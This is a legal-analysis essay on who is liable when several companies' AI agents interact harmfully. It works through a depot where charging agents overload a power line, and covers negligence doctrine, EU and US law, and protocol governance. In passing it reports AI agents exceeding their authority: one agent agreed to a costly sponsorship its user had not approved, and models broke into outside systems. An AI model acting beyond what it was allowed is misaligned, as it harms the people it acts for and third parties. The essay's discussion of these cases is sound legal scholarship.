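A duty of care is an obligation to consider the safety of the people one might harm. American courts generally recognise one when a business creates a risk of physical damage to other people's property, which includes spoiled medicine. A café on the same line that lost only an afternoon's sales would have a much weaker claim, because courts are reluctant to make defendants pay strangers for purely financial losses. The booking firm would reply that it only passed messages between companies that made their own decisions, but this defence is weaker because the firm also decided which bookings to accept.

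Breach means failing to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L. Suppose again that a cap would have cost $2,000 and that there was a 10% chance of an overload. With a loss of $90,000, P × L is $9,000, so leaving out the cap was careless. The firm would say that the chance had looked much smaller beforehand. That would excuse the firm only if the chance had looked smaller than about 2.2%, or lower still if other neighbours on the line also stood to lose something.

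Lawyers often prove negligence by comparing a firm's conduct with what others in its trade do, but coordinating AI agents is too new to have settled customs. Axios reports a similar difficulty with claims against AI makers, since norms for reasonable safety practices are still emerging. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, nevertheless expects negligence law to lead companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

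Causation is easier for the clinic to prove, because a cap would have prevented the overload. Courts rarely excuse a defendant because others reacted as it intended, and the firm sent the cheap-power signal to make the ten companies' agents charge. The firm might still argue that the companies' own decisions came between its signal and the overload.

Foreseeability is harder to establish when agents behave in unexpected ways. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that neither the developer nor the user can predict the exact steps an agent will take. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, has argued that foreseeing the general kind of failure is enough. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but not that it shows how to divide fault among several parties. At the depot, anyone could have foreseen the general kind of failure, which was too many vans on one line.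 The operator of a marketplace would have a better excuse if its agents found a new way to collude.

A victim who cannot reconstruct what happened may still win. Gabison and Xian expect that when a system is very complex or opaque, courts may decide that the harm "speaks for itself" and infer carelessness from it. In Axios, Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could find fault without examining the car's software. The inference is weaker at the depot, because a court cannot tell from a power cut which of eleven companies was careless.

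### Liability that grows with control

Gabison and Xian predict that a platform on which several companies' agents work together could be liable, and that the extent of its liability would depend on how much control it exercises, for instance by monitoring the agents' behaviour. This is their view of how existing law would extend to AI agents, and they do not report a ruling that has extended it this way.

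If the booking firm had only published electricity prices, it could have done little about the overload. If it had also registered the agents and monitored their power use, it could have warned the companies. The case for holding it liable is strongest in the depot example, where it grants every booking and so could have prevented the overload by itself.

Under a test of this kind, an operator that fears lawsuits may choose not to monitor agents so that it can later deny having had control. Courts could reduce this temptation by considering the control the operator could reasonably have exercised, as well as the control it did exercise. The booking firm had the power to refuse any booking, so it could not easily excuse itself by saying it had never looked at the total.

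In rare cases, courts have also held platforms liable for encouraging other people's wrongdoing. Gabison and Xian cite *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), in which the US Supreme Court held that companies that promoted their file-sharing software as a way to infringe copyright could be liable for their users' infringement. The cheap-power signal also encouraged the behaviour that followed, but booking cheap electricity is lawful, so this precedent would be of little help to the clinic.

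### The Amazon rulings

American courts have had to decide whether a marketplace is liable for goods that other companies sell through it, and they have disagreed.

In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a California appeal court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and burned a customer. She had bought it on Amazon from a Hong Kong company. Amazon did not make or own the battery, but it stored it, took her payment and shipped it in Amazon packaging. The court reasoned that Amazon had placed itself between the seller and the buyer and controlled important parts of the sale. In *Loomis v. Amazon.com* (2021), another California appeal court applied similar reasoning to a hoverboard that the seller had shipped without using Amazon's warehouses.

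In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), the Supreme Court of Texas reached the opposite result on facts close to those in *Bolger*. A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that another company sold through Amazon, which stored and delivered the remote. The court held that a company counts as a seller under Texas product liability law only if it held legal title to the product at some point, no matter how much it controlled the sale and delivery.

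The California rulings support Gabison and Xian's prediction that liability will fall on whoever has control, but the Texas ruling goes against it. If courts accept that an AI agent is a product, an online store that sells agents could be strictly liable for a defective one in California but not in Texas.

The rulings are less useful for interaction failures. In each case, a plaintiff claimed that a particular product was defective and that Amazon should be liable for it along with the manufacturer. None of the ten depot agents was defective. The clinic's complaint is about the booking firm's own rules, and it would be the same in Texas as in California.

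### Why not make the orchestrator's developer pay?

Gabison and Xian warn that if only the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, is liable, the makers of the other agents have no reason to improve them. Making the orchestrator's developer pay for everything that goes wrong would still be the simplest rule, and victims would have one obvious company to sue.

Suppose an orchestrator passes invoices to another company's agent, which misreads one in fifty. If the orchestrator's developer pays for every mistake, the other company gains nothing by reducing the error rate. The developer could switch to a better agent or demand repayment, but it would need records showing which agent made the mistake. The rule would work better if the developer had to pay the victim first and could then recover money from whichever company was at fault. This still would not help in a case like the depot,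 where no agent made a mistake.

Gabison and Xian expect courts to avoid dividing liability by each agent's contribution, because those contributions are complicated to estimate. They think courts that cannot separate the causes will fall back on joint and several liability. Courts might even treat systems of many agents as a risky activity and apply strict liability. Calo thinks this is unlikely under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful.

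### Parts that nobody chose in advance

American product liability law has a rule for products that contain several companies' parts. The maker of a part that is not defective is generally not liable when the finished product causes harm, unless it played a substantial role in fitting the part into that product. A company that sells ordinary switches does not have to study every machine that will contain one. The assembler is responsible for the combination because it chose the switch and knows the machine.

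This component-parts rule assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. Srinivasan argues that it fits AI agents poorly because an orchestrator can choose which agents to use while it works. For example, a delivery company's orchestrator might need a forecast of the next day's deliveries. It could search a public list and pick a forecasting agent from a company that the orchestrator's developer has never heard of, then pick a different one the following day. The developer built the orchestrator but never specified the part, and the delivery company did not know that the forecasting agent existed. A court would have to decide whether either the developer or the delivery company was the assembler.

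A court might do better to examine the orchestrator's rule for choosing agents than any single choice. The developer decided in advance which lists the orchestrator could search, what checks an agent had to pass and what it could do without a person's approval. These are design decisions, so a court can ask whether a better design was available. This approach would cover an orchestrator that selects an obviously unreliable agent, but not several good agents that cause harm only in combination, unless the developer should have tested for that.

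At the depot the rule does not fit at all, because nobody assembled the ten agents into a product. Ten customers each brought one.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took all reasonable care. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones.

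The directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Anyone who develops software commercially is a manufacturer, including a company that develops it for its own use. The booking firm would therefore be the manufacturer of its layer, and a European court could avoid the American argument over whether software is a product or a service. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is outside the rules. A layer from before December 2026 could still come under them if the firm later modified it substantially, for example with an update that made it riskier than the original design.

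A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including those connected to it. This requirement suits interaction failures unusually well. A court would have to take into account that ten agents would use the booking layer, because the firm knew they would. The agents' developers could also expect other agents to be present, but an agent that can see only its own booking cannot limit the total.

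Other parts of the test would matter in different cases:

- **Learning:** a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour.
- **Safety products:** if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts towards a finding that it is defective. The Spanish Supreme Court reasoned similarly about collision-avoidance units in aircraft. If the booking firm had sold its layer as protection for the power line, the omission of a cap would be very hard to defend.
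- **Later improvements:** a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. The booking firm could add a cap the next morning without conceding the case.

A manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that legal requirements caused the defect, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The booking firm could not use the second defence by saying that it had never asked about the line, because the defence depends on what knowledge was accessible, and the power company knew the line's rating.

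### Whose component is it?

Under the directive, another company's digital service can also count as a component of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without that service. If a charger maker sells chargers that include the booking service and the service is defective, both the maker and the booking firm can be liable.

This applies only if the connection is within the control of the product's manufacturer, meaning that the manufacturer made, authorised or consented to it. According to the directive's explanatory text, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others. A developer would therefore not become responsible for every agent that can message the developer's own agent through a common protocol.

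An orchestrator that chooses agents while it works falls somewhere between these cases. Its developer can argue that the software only made connections possible. A victim can answer that the software also searches for an agent, selects it and gives it a task, and that the developer authorised these choices when designing the software. The victim seems to have the better argument, but courts have yet to settle the point. If the developer wins, the victim can still sue the maker of the chosen agent, provided that the agent was itself defective.

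The rule for online marketplaces is narrower than the one in *Bolger*. A platform that merely connects buyers and sellers is liable only if it presents a product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the platform, or a trader under its authority, was supplying it. Even then, the platform can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

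### Help with evidence

Victims must still prove the defect, their damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways.

Once a victim has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to compile new documents from existing records, such as a single list of the afternoon's bookings with a running total. But the directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. A victim who sued only the booking firm would need a separate national rule to obtain the charger company's logs.

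The directive also requires courts to presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them:

| What the court finds | What it then presumes | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant withheld evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective | Useful if the booking firm refuses to hand over its records |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective | Useful only if such a rule required a cap |
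| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | The product was defective | Little use, since the layer met its specification |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | Useful, since a missing cap typically leads to overloads |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | More useful where agents' behaviour is hard to explain |

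The presumption about safety rules could make a logging law more effective. If a law requires a product to record its operation and the product cannot do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, so a company could no longer benefit from having no log.

### Who can claim, and for what

Suppose the power cut spoils insulin that a woman on the depot's power line keeps in her home refrigerator. She could claim for it under the directive. If a court found both the booking layer and one of the agents defective, she could demand the full amount from either manufacturer, which could then seek a contribution from the other. The power company's failure to mention the line's rating would not reduce what the manufacturers owed her, nor would a limit on liability in the booking firm's contracts.

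The clinic could not make the same claim, because the directive gives a right to compensation only to natural persons, meaning people and not companies. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a doctor who personally owned the clinic and its medicine could not claim either. A patient injured by the spoiled medicine could claim.

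This is a serious limitation for coordination layers, because the companies that deploy agents on them deal mostly with other companies. A retailer whose pricing agent sold its stock at a loss, or a trader whose orders went astray, would suffer only financial loss, which the directive does not cover even for individuals. Like the clinic, they would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law, which the directive leaves unchanged.

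### Differences between countries

Each member state has to write a directive into national law, because directives do not apply directly. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline, and CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland has to meet it as well. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025), current on 17 August 2026, found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and that Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills. A&O Shearman's *Germany* reports that the German parliament had held its first reading in March and planned for the law to take effect on the deadline.

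Covington found differences between countries that could matter after an accident between agents, although the aim was to give every country the same rules. Denmark's bill would expressly let courts order a defendant to create new documents from existing information, while Finland's would let them decide only how a defendant presents evidence that already exists. Nine of the countries chose to keep the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, but Finland's bill leaves it out. If several companies' agents developed a harmful pattern that no expert had seen, a manufacturer might therefore escape liability in Sweden but not in Finland.

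### What deployers can no longer say

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the depot were in California, a delivery company could not defend itself by saying that its agent, rather than anyone at the company, had decided to book.

The statute does not make the company liable, however. According to Yao, it rules out autonomy as a sole defence but leaves open how to divide responsibility between the user, the developer and the system's design. The delivery company could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, or that the line would have tripped even without its booking.

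Srinivasan adds that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the excuse. The natural reading is that each loses it for its own system. But the booking firm did not develop or modify any of the ten agents, and it is debatable whether it "used" them, so it might still argue that other companies' agents caused the overload autonomously. A court could reject that argument on ordinary negligence principles, because the firm's own rule allowed the agents to cause the overload.

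Apart from AB 316, deployers have to meet the ordinary standard of care. Gabison and Xian write that a company that chooses an unsuitable agent without checking it may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts choosing other agents, the company's failure to monitor is more likely to count as negligent supervision. The care required rises with the danger, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday. The delivery companies at the depot could argue that booking a charging slot is much closer to booking a holiday.

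Yao suggests that courts look in the log for where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The test works well there because he had authorised the search for an invitation but not a large payment. At the depot, courts would find no such departure because every agent did what its company wanted.

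British regulators have taken a position similar to California's. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial services. The forum's *The Future of Agentic AI*, published in March 2026, discusses how existing rules apply to AI agents, but warns readers not to treat it as current or future policy. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the forum holds that organisations remain responsible for complying with the law however autonomous their agents are.

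That principle concerns each organisation's own legal duties, such as data protection and consumer rights. It does not determine who compensates a neighbour when every organisation has complied with its duties. The forum does warn, in a passage that the law firm Wiggin quotes, that growing interactions between agents and a lack of transparency "may make it harder to establish responsibility".

### Proposals in the United States

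The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. Legal experts doubt that current law can make them liable. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would count as a crime if a person did it.

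Members of Congress have proposed new liability rules for AI. The AI LEAD Act would let victims bring product liability claims in federal court (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). The Trump America AI Act, a broader discussion draft, would also override some state rules on AI (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

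Two more proposals followed in the autumn, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy addresses hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

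| Proposal | Stage | Who could be liable | Basis of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it | Product liability |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Developers and deployers | Failing in a duty to prevent foreseeable harm |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced in the Senate, October 2026 | Developers, and those who deploy agents | Hacking by agents |
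| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Developers | Harm by agents, even if the developer took reasonable care |

Accounts of the Hawley–Murphy bill differ on how badly a developer must have behaved to be liable. Before the bill was introduced, Hawley spoke of reckless design and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Stanciuc describes liability for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds closer to ordinary negligence. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than negligence.

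Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing liability principles are flexible enough to apply to AI, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. His advice is consistent with Calo's prediction that courts will not impose strict liability on AI makers. If Calo is right, Congress would have to pass a law to create the rule Ohm wants.

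None of the four proposals, as these accounts describe them, singles out the operator of a coordination layer. The hacking bill would not apply to the depot, because nobody broke into anything there. The CLAIM Act might give the clinic a claim against the developers of the ten agents, who could have done the least about the overload. It probably would not cover the booking firm, because the firm's layer applies fixed rules and is not an AI agent. The Act's strict rule could help victims find somebody to pay, but it would put little pressure on the company that could most easily have added the cap.

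The same gap appears in the voluntary commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026. According to Roll Call, the commitments make every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", a standard that all ten developers at the depot could truthfully say they had met.

### Europe's abandoned second law

The European Commission's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have supplemented the product rules by helping victims who bring fault-based claims. It would have covered businesses as well as individuals, so it could have helped the clinic.

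The withdrawal has not ended the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that build and use AI. Recent incidents with AI agents have strengthened calls for a new law. In the United States, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise found in December that important gaps remained, especially for AI model developers.

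Reviving the old proposal would only partly help the clinic. Its rules applied to harm from AI systems, and the booking firm could argue that a program with a fixed limit of 100 kW per agent is not an AI system. A new law would cover the depot case more reliably if it applied to any software that coordinates AI agents, whether or not the software itself uses AI.

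## Open protocols and other layers that nobody operates

A law covering all software that coordinates AI agents would still need someone to apply it to, and some layers have no operator. Suppose the depot had no booking firm and the agents instead asked the chargers directly for power through an open protocol. The protocol requires a charger to grant any request of up to 100 kW and has no rule for chargers that share a line. The charger maker and the agents' developers all implement it correctly. When electricity becomes cheap, ten agents ask for 100 kW each, ten chargers grant it, and the clinic loses its medicine as before.

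Nobody received all ten requests, so nobody could have refused the ninth. But people still made four separate decisions that led to the overload.

| Decision | Who made it | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The protocol's maintainers | Require chargers on one line to share its capacity |
| Implementing it | The charger maker and the agents' developers | Add a limit that the protocol does not require |
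| Hosting it | The depot's owner, who runs the chargers | Set each charger to 80 kW |
| Relying on it | The ten delivery companies | Ask whether anyone had tested ten vans at once |

The clinic would probably start with the charger maker and the depot's owner. Both businesses deal in physical equipment, and a court could apply negligence law to them much as it would to the booking firm. But some layers have no host either. In what Reid and colleagues call an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The people who wrote the protocol may be the only ones whose decision affected every agent.

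### Who can change a protocol

Anyone can submit a written proposal to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals, and two lead maintainers can veto any decision. MCP's published rules give the lead maintainers' role its traditional open-source nickname, "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. Two-thirds of the core maintainers and LF Projects, a company linked to the Linux Foundation, must then approve those changes.

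Maintainers hold their seats as individuals, and no company has a reserved place. But many of them work for companies with a stake in the protocol. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced two appointments in April, a lead maintainer from Anthropic and a core maintainer from Amazon Web Services.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which has housed MCP since December 2025, decides on budgets, members and new projects. It leaves technical decisions to the maintainers, according to a Model Context Protocol statement from the time of the move. The foundation had more than 250 members by August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), but membership does not carry a vote on the specification.

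Companies hold the votes in Agent2Agent (A2A). Under its March 2026 charter, from before it joined the same foundation, eight companies each appointed one employee to a steering committee: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. The committee aims for consensus but can decide by a majority of those present if it has to vote. Four members make a quorum, so three votes can decide a matter when only four attend. Under the charter, this is a start-up arrangement, and the committee can choose a different one after 18 months.

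If the clinic sued whoever had approved a bad rule, it would face eight individuals for an MCP rule and eight large companies for an A2A rule. It could argue that MCP's maintainers were doing their jobs and that their employers should pay, but the employers would point out that the maintainers hold their seats as individuals.

Neither group can make anybody install a new version. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that direct competitors can share a protocol only if none of them controls it. That is probably right, but the lack of control also makes it harder to hold any of them responsible.

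### Blood banks, roof trusses and swimming pools

No court appears to have ruled on whether the writers of a protocol for AI agents owe a duty of care to people its rules harm. American courts have often considered the same question about other standards, and most have found no duty.

The best-known exception is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion in August 1984. The association wrote the standards that the blood bank followed, but it did not collect or supply the blood. No direct test for HIV was available, but blood banks could have screened donors with a hepatitis test, because many people at risk of HIV had also had hepatitis B. The association declined to recommend this. A jury found the association negligent and 30% responsible for Snyder's $1.35 million in damages, and the court upheld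 the verdict.

The court relied heavily on the association's control over its members. The association inspected and accredited blood banks, and New Jersey accepted its inspections in place of the state's own, so a bank that failed one could lose its licence. The director of Snyder's blood bank called the standards "basically the Bible of the blood center" and testified that the bank would have used a screening test if the association had recommended one.

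The association also knew of the danger. In December 1982 one of its doctors wrote in an internal memo that his best guess at the cause of AIDS was an infectious agent that blood could spread. Although the evidence was not yet conclusive, the court held that a danger only has to be foreseeable to create a duty. The association had also invited others to rely on it. In 1983 it assured the public that the chance of catching AIDS from a transfusion was remote, and patients had no way to check the blood themselves.

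Three years later, the California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), finding no duty. A baby had contracted HIV from a transfusion in December 1984, and the family blamed the same association for failing to recommend the same kind of test. Bexis (2022) quotes some of the court's reasoning in a survey written from the defendants' side. The judges feared that liability would discourage open scientific debate and make organisations reluctant to reconsider their standards, and they wanted to protect a professional association that acts in good faith while the science is unsettled.

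The judges disagreed mainly about policy. Differences in control do not fully explain the two results, because California had also written the association's standards into its rules for blood banks. The one dissenting judge in New Jersey would also have held the association liable only if it had acted in bad faith.

The Illinois Appellate Court gave more weight to control in *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber Co* (1999). Roof trusses collapsed at a shopping centre and injured three carpenters. A lumber company had supplied the trusses with a sheet of bracing instructions from the Truss Plate Institute, a trade association. The court held that the institute owed the carpenters no duty because it offered the sheet only as a guide and could not control who used it or how. The lumber company already had a newer, fuller version but had not passed it on. A dissenting judge argued that 18 engineering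 drawings showing how to brace a roof were a blueprint, whatever the institute called them, and compared them to the assembly instructions that come with a bicycle.

Courts also reached different results in cases against the swimming pool industry's trade association. In *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), a New Jersey trial court held that the association owed no duty to a man paralysed by a dive into shallow water. In another diving case, a Washington state court later upheld a jury verdict that made the association responsible for 60% of an $11 million loss.

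A more recent ruling went further than *Snyder*. The International Association of Fire Fighters sued the National Fire Protection Association over a standard for protective clothing. The union said the standard effectively forced manufacturers to use PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, some of which can cause cancer. According to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Labor* (2024), the judge let the negligence claim proceed. The judge reasoned that manufacturers would foreseeably follow the standard, so the organisation had a duty to ensure that following it would not harm firefighters, even though other companies made the clothing. The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true, and the case never reached trial. Both sides asked the court to dismiss it in October 2025, and the union said a new standard had resolved the dispute, according to Bloomberg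 Government's *New Firefighters’ Gear Standard Resolves Lawsuit, Union Says* (2025).

Under the reasoning in *Bailey*, the maintainers of the depot's charging protocol would owe the clinic nothing, because they inspect nobody and cannot force anyone to comply. Under the Massachusetts reasoning, they might owe it a duty, because they publish the protocol for developers to follow. It might be easy to prove that they knew of the risk. MCP's rules, for example, require maintainers to record their decisions, and the discussions that led to them, where others can read them. If someone had warned there that chargers on one line could overload it, the clinic's lawyers could find the message.

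Maintainers can also gain control even if the protocol stays the same. If a regulator or a large marketplace admitted only agents that the maintainers had certified, the maintainers would have something close to the blood association's power, and a court would have more reason to impose a similar duty.

### Free software in European law

The EU's new product liability directive excludes non-commercial open-source software. Its explanatory text adds that information, such as bare source code, is not a product. A protocol specification is a written document, so the directive probably would not cover it even without the open-source exclusion.

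The exclusion protects the volunteers who write the code, but not a company that builds it into a product. Suppose the charger maker installs a free program that implements the protocol in its chargers. If that program is defective, the charger maker is liable for the damage as if it had written the program itself. Developers lose the exclusion if they charge for the software, or if they ask for personal data and use it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away an agent toolkit to attract customers to its paid cloud service is harder to classify.

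The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, creates a separate category for "open-source software stewards". A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but is not the software's manufacturer. The Linux Foundation probably qualifies for some of its projects. Individual volunteers do not qualify, nor do bodies that publish a written protocol but no software.

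A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, so far as it takes part in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules. Manufacturers have heavier duties, including checking the open-source components they use and telling the maintainers about any vulnerability they find. Most of the act applies from December 2027.

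These duties concern security, so they would apply to the depot's problem only indirectly. A missing rule for shared lines becomes a security vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it, for instance by sending a false price signal to trip the breaker. The steward has nothing to report under these duties if a genuine price signal trips the breaker.

### Three blockchain cases

Courts have already dealt with software that nobody admits to running. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, and it can store programs that run automatically when someone uses them. A program's developers can give up the power to change it or hand that power to a large group of strangers.

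**Ooki DAO.** In 2021 the founders of a cryptocurrency trading protocol transferred control of it to a DAO, a "decentralised autonomous organisation" whose members vote with digital tokens. One founder told members that regulators would then have nobody to give orders to, since everything would belong to the community. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading business and delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website. In December 2022 William Orrick, a federal judge in California, held that the token holders formed an unincorporated association, which the regulator could sue as a group.

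Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down. The judgment stands but did not require individual token holders to pay, and it is a weak precedent because neither the DAO nor any token holder contested the merits. In a separate lawsuit over a theft from the protocol, another California judge ruled in 2023 that token holders might be partners, who can be personally liable for a partnership's debts.

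A2A's steering committee also decides by voting, so the clinic might argue that the eight companies on the committee form an association too. The companies are unlikely to be partners, because partners must run a business together for profit, and the committee sells nothing.

***Risley v. Uniswap.*** Uniswap is a set of programs through which people exchange digital tokens without an intermediary. Nessa Risley and other buyers lost money on fraudulent tokens. They could not identify the sellers, so they sued the company that developed Uniswap, its founder and its investors. In August 2023 Katherine Polk Failla, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the case. She compared it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody had used the car to rob a bank. In February 2025 an appeal court upheld her decision on the federal securities claims and returned the state-law claims to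 her. She dismissed those in March 2026.

The ruling protects developers whose software works properly while other people misuse it. It would be less useful to the developers who wrote the depot's charging protocol, because nobody at the depot misused anything. The harm came from using the protocol exactly as designed.

In England, the company Tulip Trading claimed that hackers had cut off its access to bitcoin worth billions of dollars. It argued that the developers who maintained Bitcoin's software owed a duty to owners and should write a change to restore its access. The developers replied that they were a shifting group of volunteers and that users could refuse to install any change they wrote. The High Court rejected the claim in 2022 without a trial. The Court of Appeal revived it in February 2023, holding that developers who control software that other people's property depends on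 might owe those people a duty.

The question never reached trial. Tulip Trading belonged to Craig Wright, who said he had invented Bitcoin. In 2024 a judge in another case found that he had not and that he had forged documents, and Tulip Trading then dropped its claim. English law therefore has an appeal ruling that such a duty is arguable but no ruling that it exists.

The three cases suggest that courts consider who has power over the software, even when it is described as "decentralised". Token holders who could vote to change a protocol were in a worse position than developers whose finished programs other people had misused. A maintainer who can still repair a known defect, as in *Tulip Trading*, falls between them.

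### Would liability stop people publishing protocols?

Liability could ruin the writers of a successful free protocol, because they earn nothing from each new user, but every new user adds to the harm one mistake can cause. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, reports that the pool association filed for bankruptcy protection in August 2002 to avoid defending several claims that its standards had caused severe injuries. Standards also benefit people who never pay for them. Heidt (2010) notes that they let buyers replace one maker's part with another's. A common protocol similarly lets a delivery company change its agent without changing its chargers.

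The Californian judges' worry about reconsidering standards also applies to protocols. Maintainers have a reason to delay a safer version if publishing it looks like an admission that the old one was dangerous.

But standard-setters may exaggerate the threat from liability. In an earlier Californian case, which the Illinois Appellate Court discusses, a trade association that inspected and listed products said liability would force it to stop. The judges called this "vastly overblown", because the association only had to do its chosen task with reasonable care, and it had offered no financial evidence. The blood association also kept writing standards after losing to Snyder.

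Without liability, a known defect may remain because everyone waits for somebody else to fix it. The firefighters' union sued in 2023, and by 2025 it had a standard it could accept. The lawsuit gave the standard-setter a reason to hurry, though it may not have been the only reason for the change.

Sometimes maintainers lack money rather than motivation. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for two years in OpenSSL, free software that protected a large share of the world's websites. Some of the richest companies in the world relied on OpenSSL, but its developers had been receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations. Threatening the developers with a lawsuit would not have given them the money to hire another programmer. If the companies had expected to pay for harm from the code they used, they would have had a reason to fund its inspection. Several of them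 did start funding this work after the flaw became public.

Companies that put a protocol into their products or run equipment with it should therefore pay for ordinary mistakes. They earn money from the protocol, can test it where they use it, and can pass on the cost in their prices. At the depot, the charger maker and the owner would pay.

The writers should have a narrower duty to publish a warning when they know that following their rules could injure people or damage property. Issuing a warning takes little effort, requires no control over anybody and leaves the maintainers free to debate the best repair. It would also help the clinic, because a charger maker that ignored a published warning would struggle to claim that it had taken reasonable care. The blood association would have breached even this duty, since it reassured the public while its own doctor suspected that blood could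 carry the disease.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Agents can also develop a shared rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose the price of electricity at the depot usually falls at about 2 p.m. and late arrivals often find every charger taken. Over several months, each agent learns from its own results to plug in at exactly 2 p.m. A new company's agent soon does the same, because otherwise its vans go out half charged. The agents now follow a norm as strict as any protocol, and one day the simultaneous charging overloads the line.

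Such norms can be useful. In simulations by Piatti and colleagues, fishing agents sometimes settled on a sustainable catch that no rule required. But when a norm is harmful, there is no author to warn or sue and no maintainer to issue a corrected version.

Mukherjee and Chang still offer a way to look for responsible people. They would use an AI system's design as evidence about the people behind it, and draw a graph showing how the people, organisations and AI systems involved influenced one another. A court would then divide responsibility among the people who developed, adapted, deployed and used the systems. One of their case studies is a cartel of pricing algorithms.

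At the depot, the graph would show ten agents that had each adapted to the other nine, so it would not lead back to a single origin. It could still show that one developer had built an agent to pursue early slots without limit, or that a company's staff had seen the surge every afternoon and done nothing. A court could judge each of those decisions separately. The method is less helpful if every developer made a sensible choice and nobody could see the pattern.

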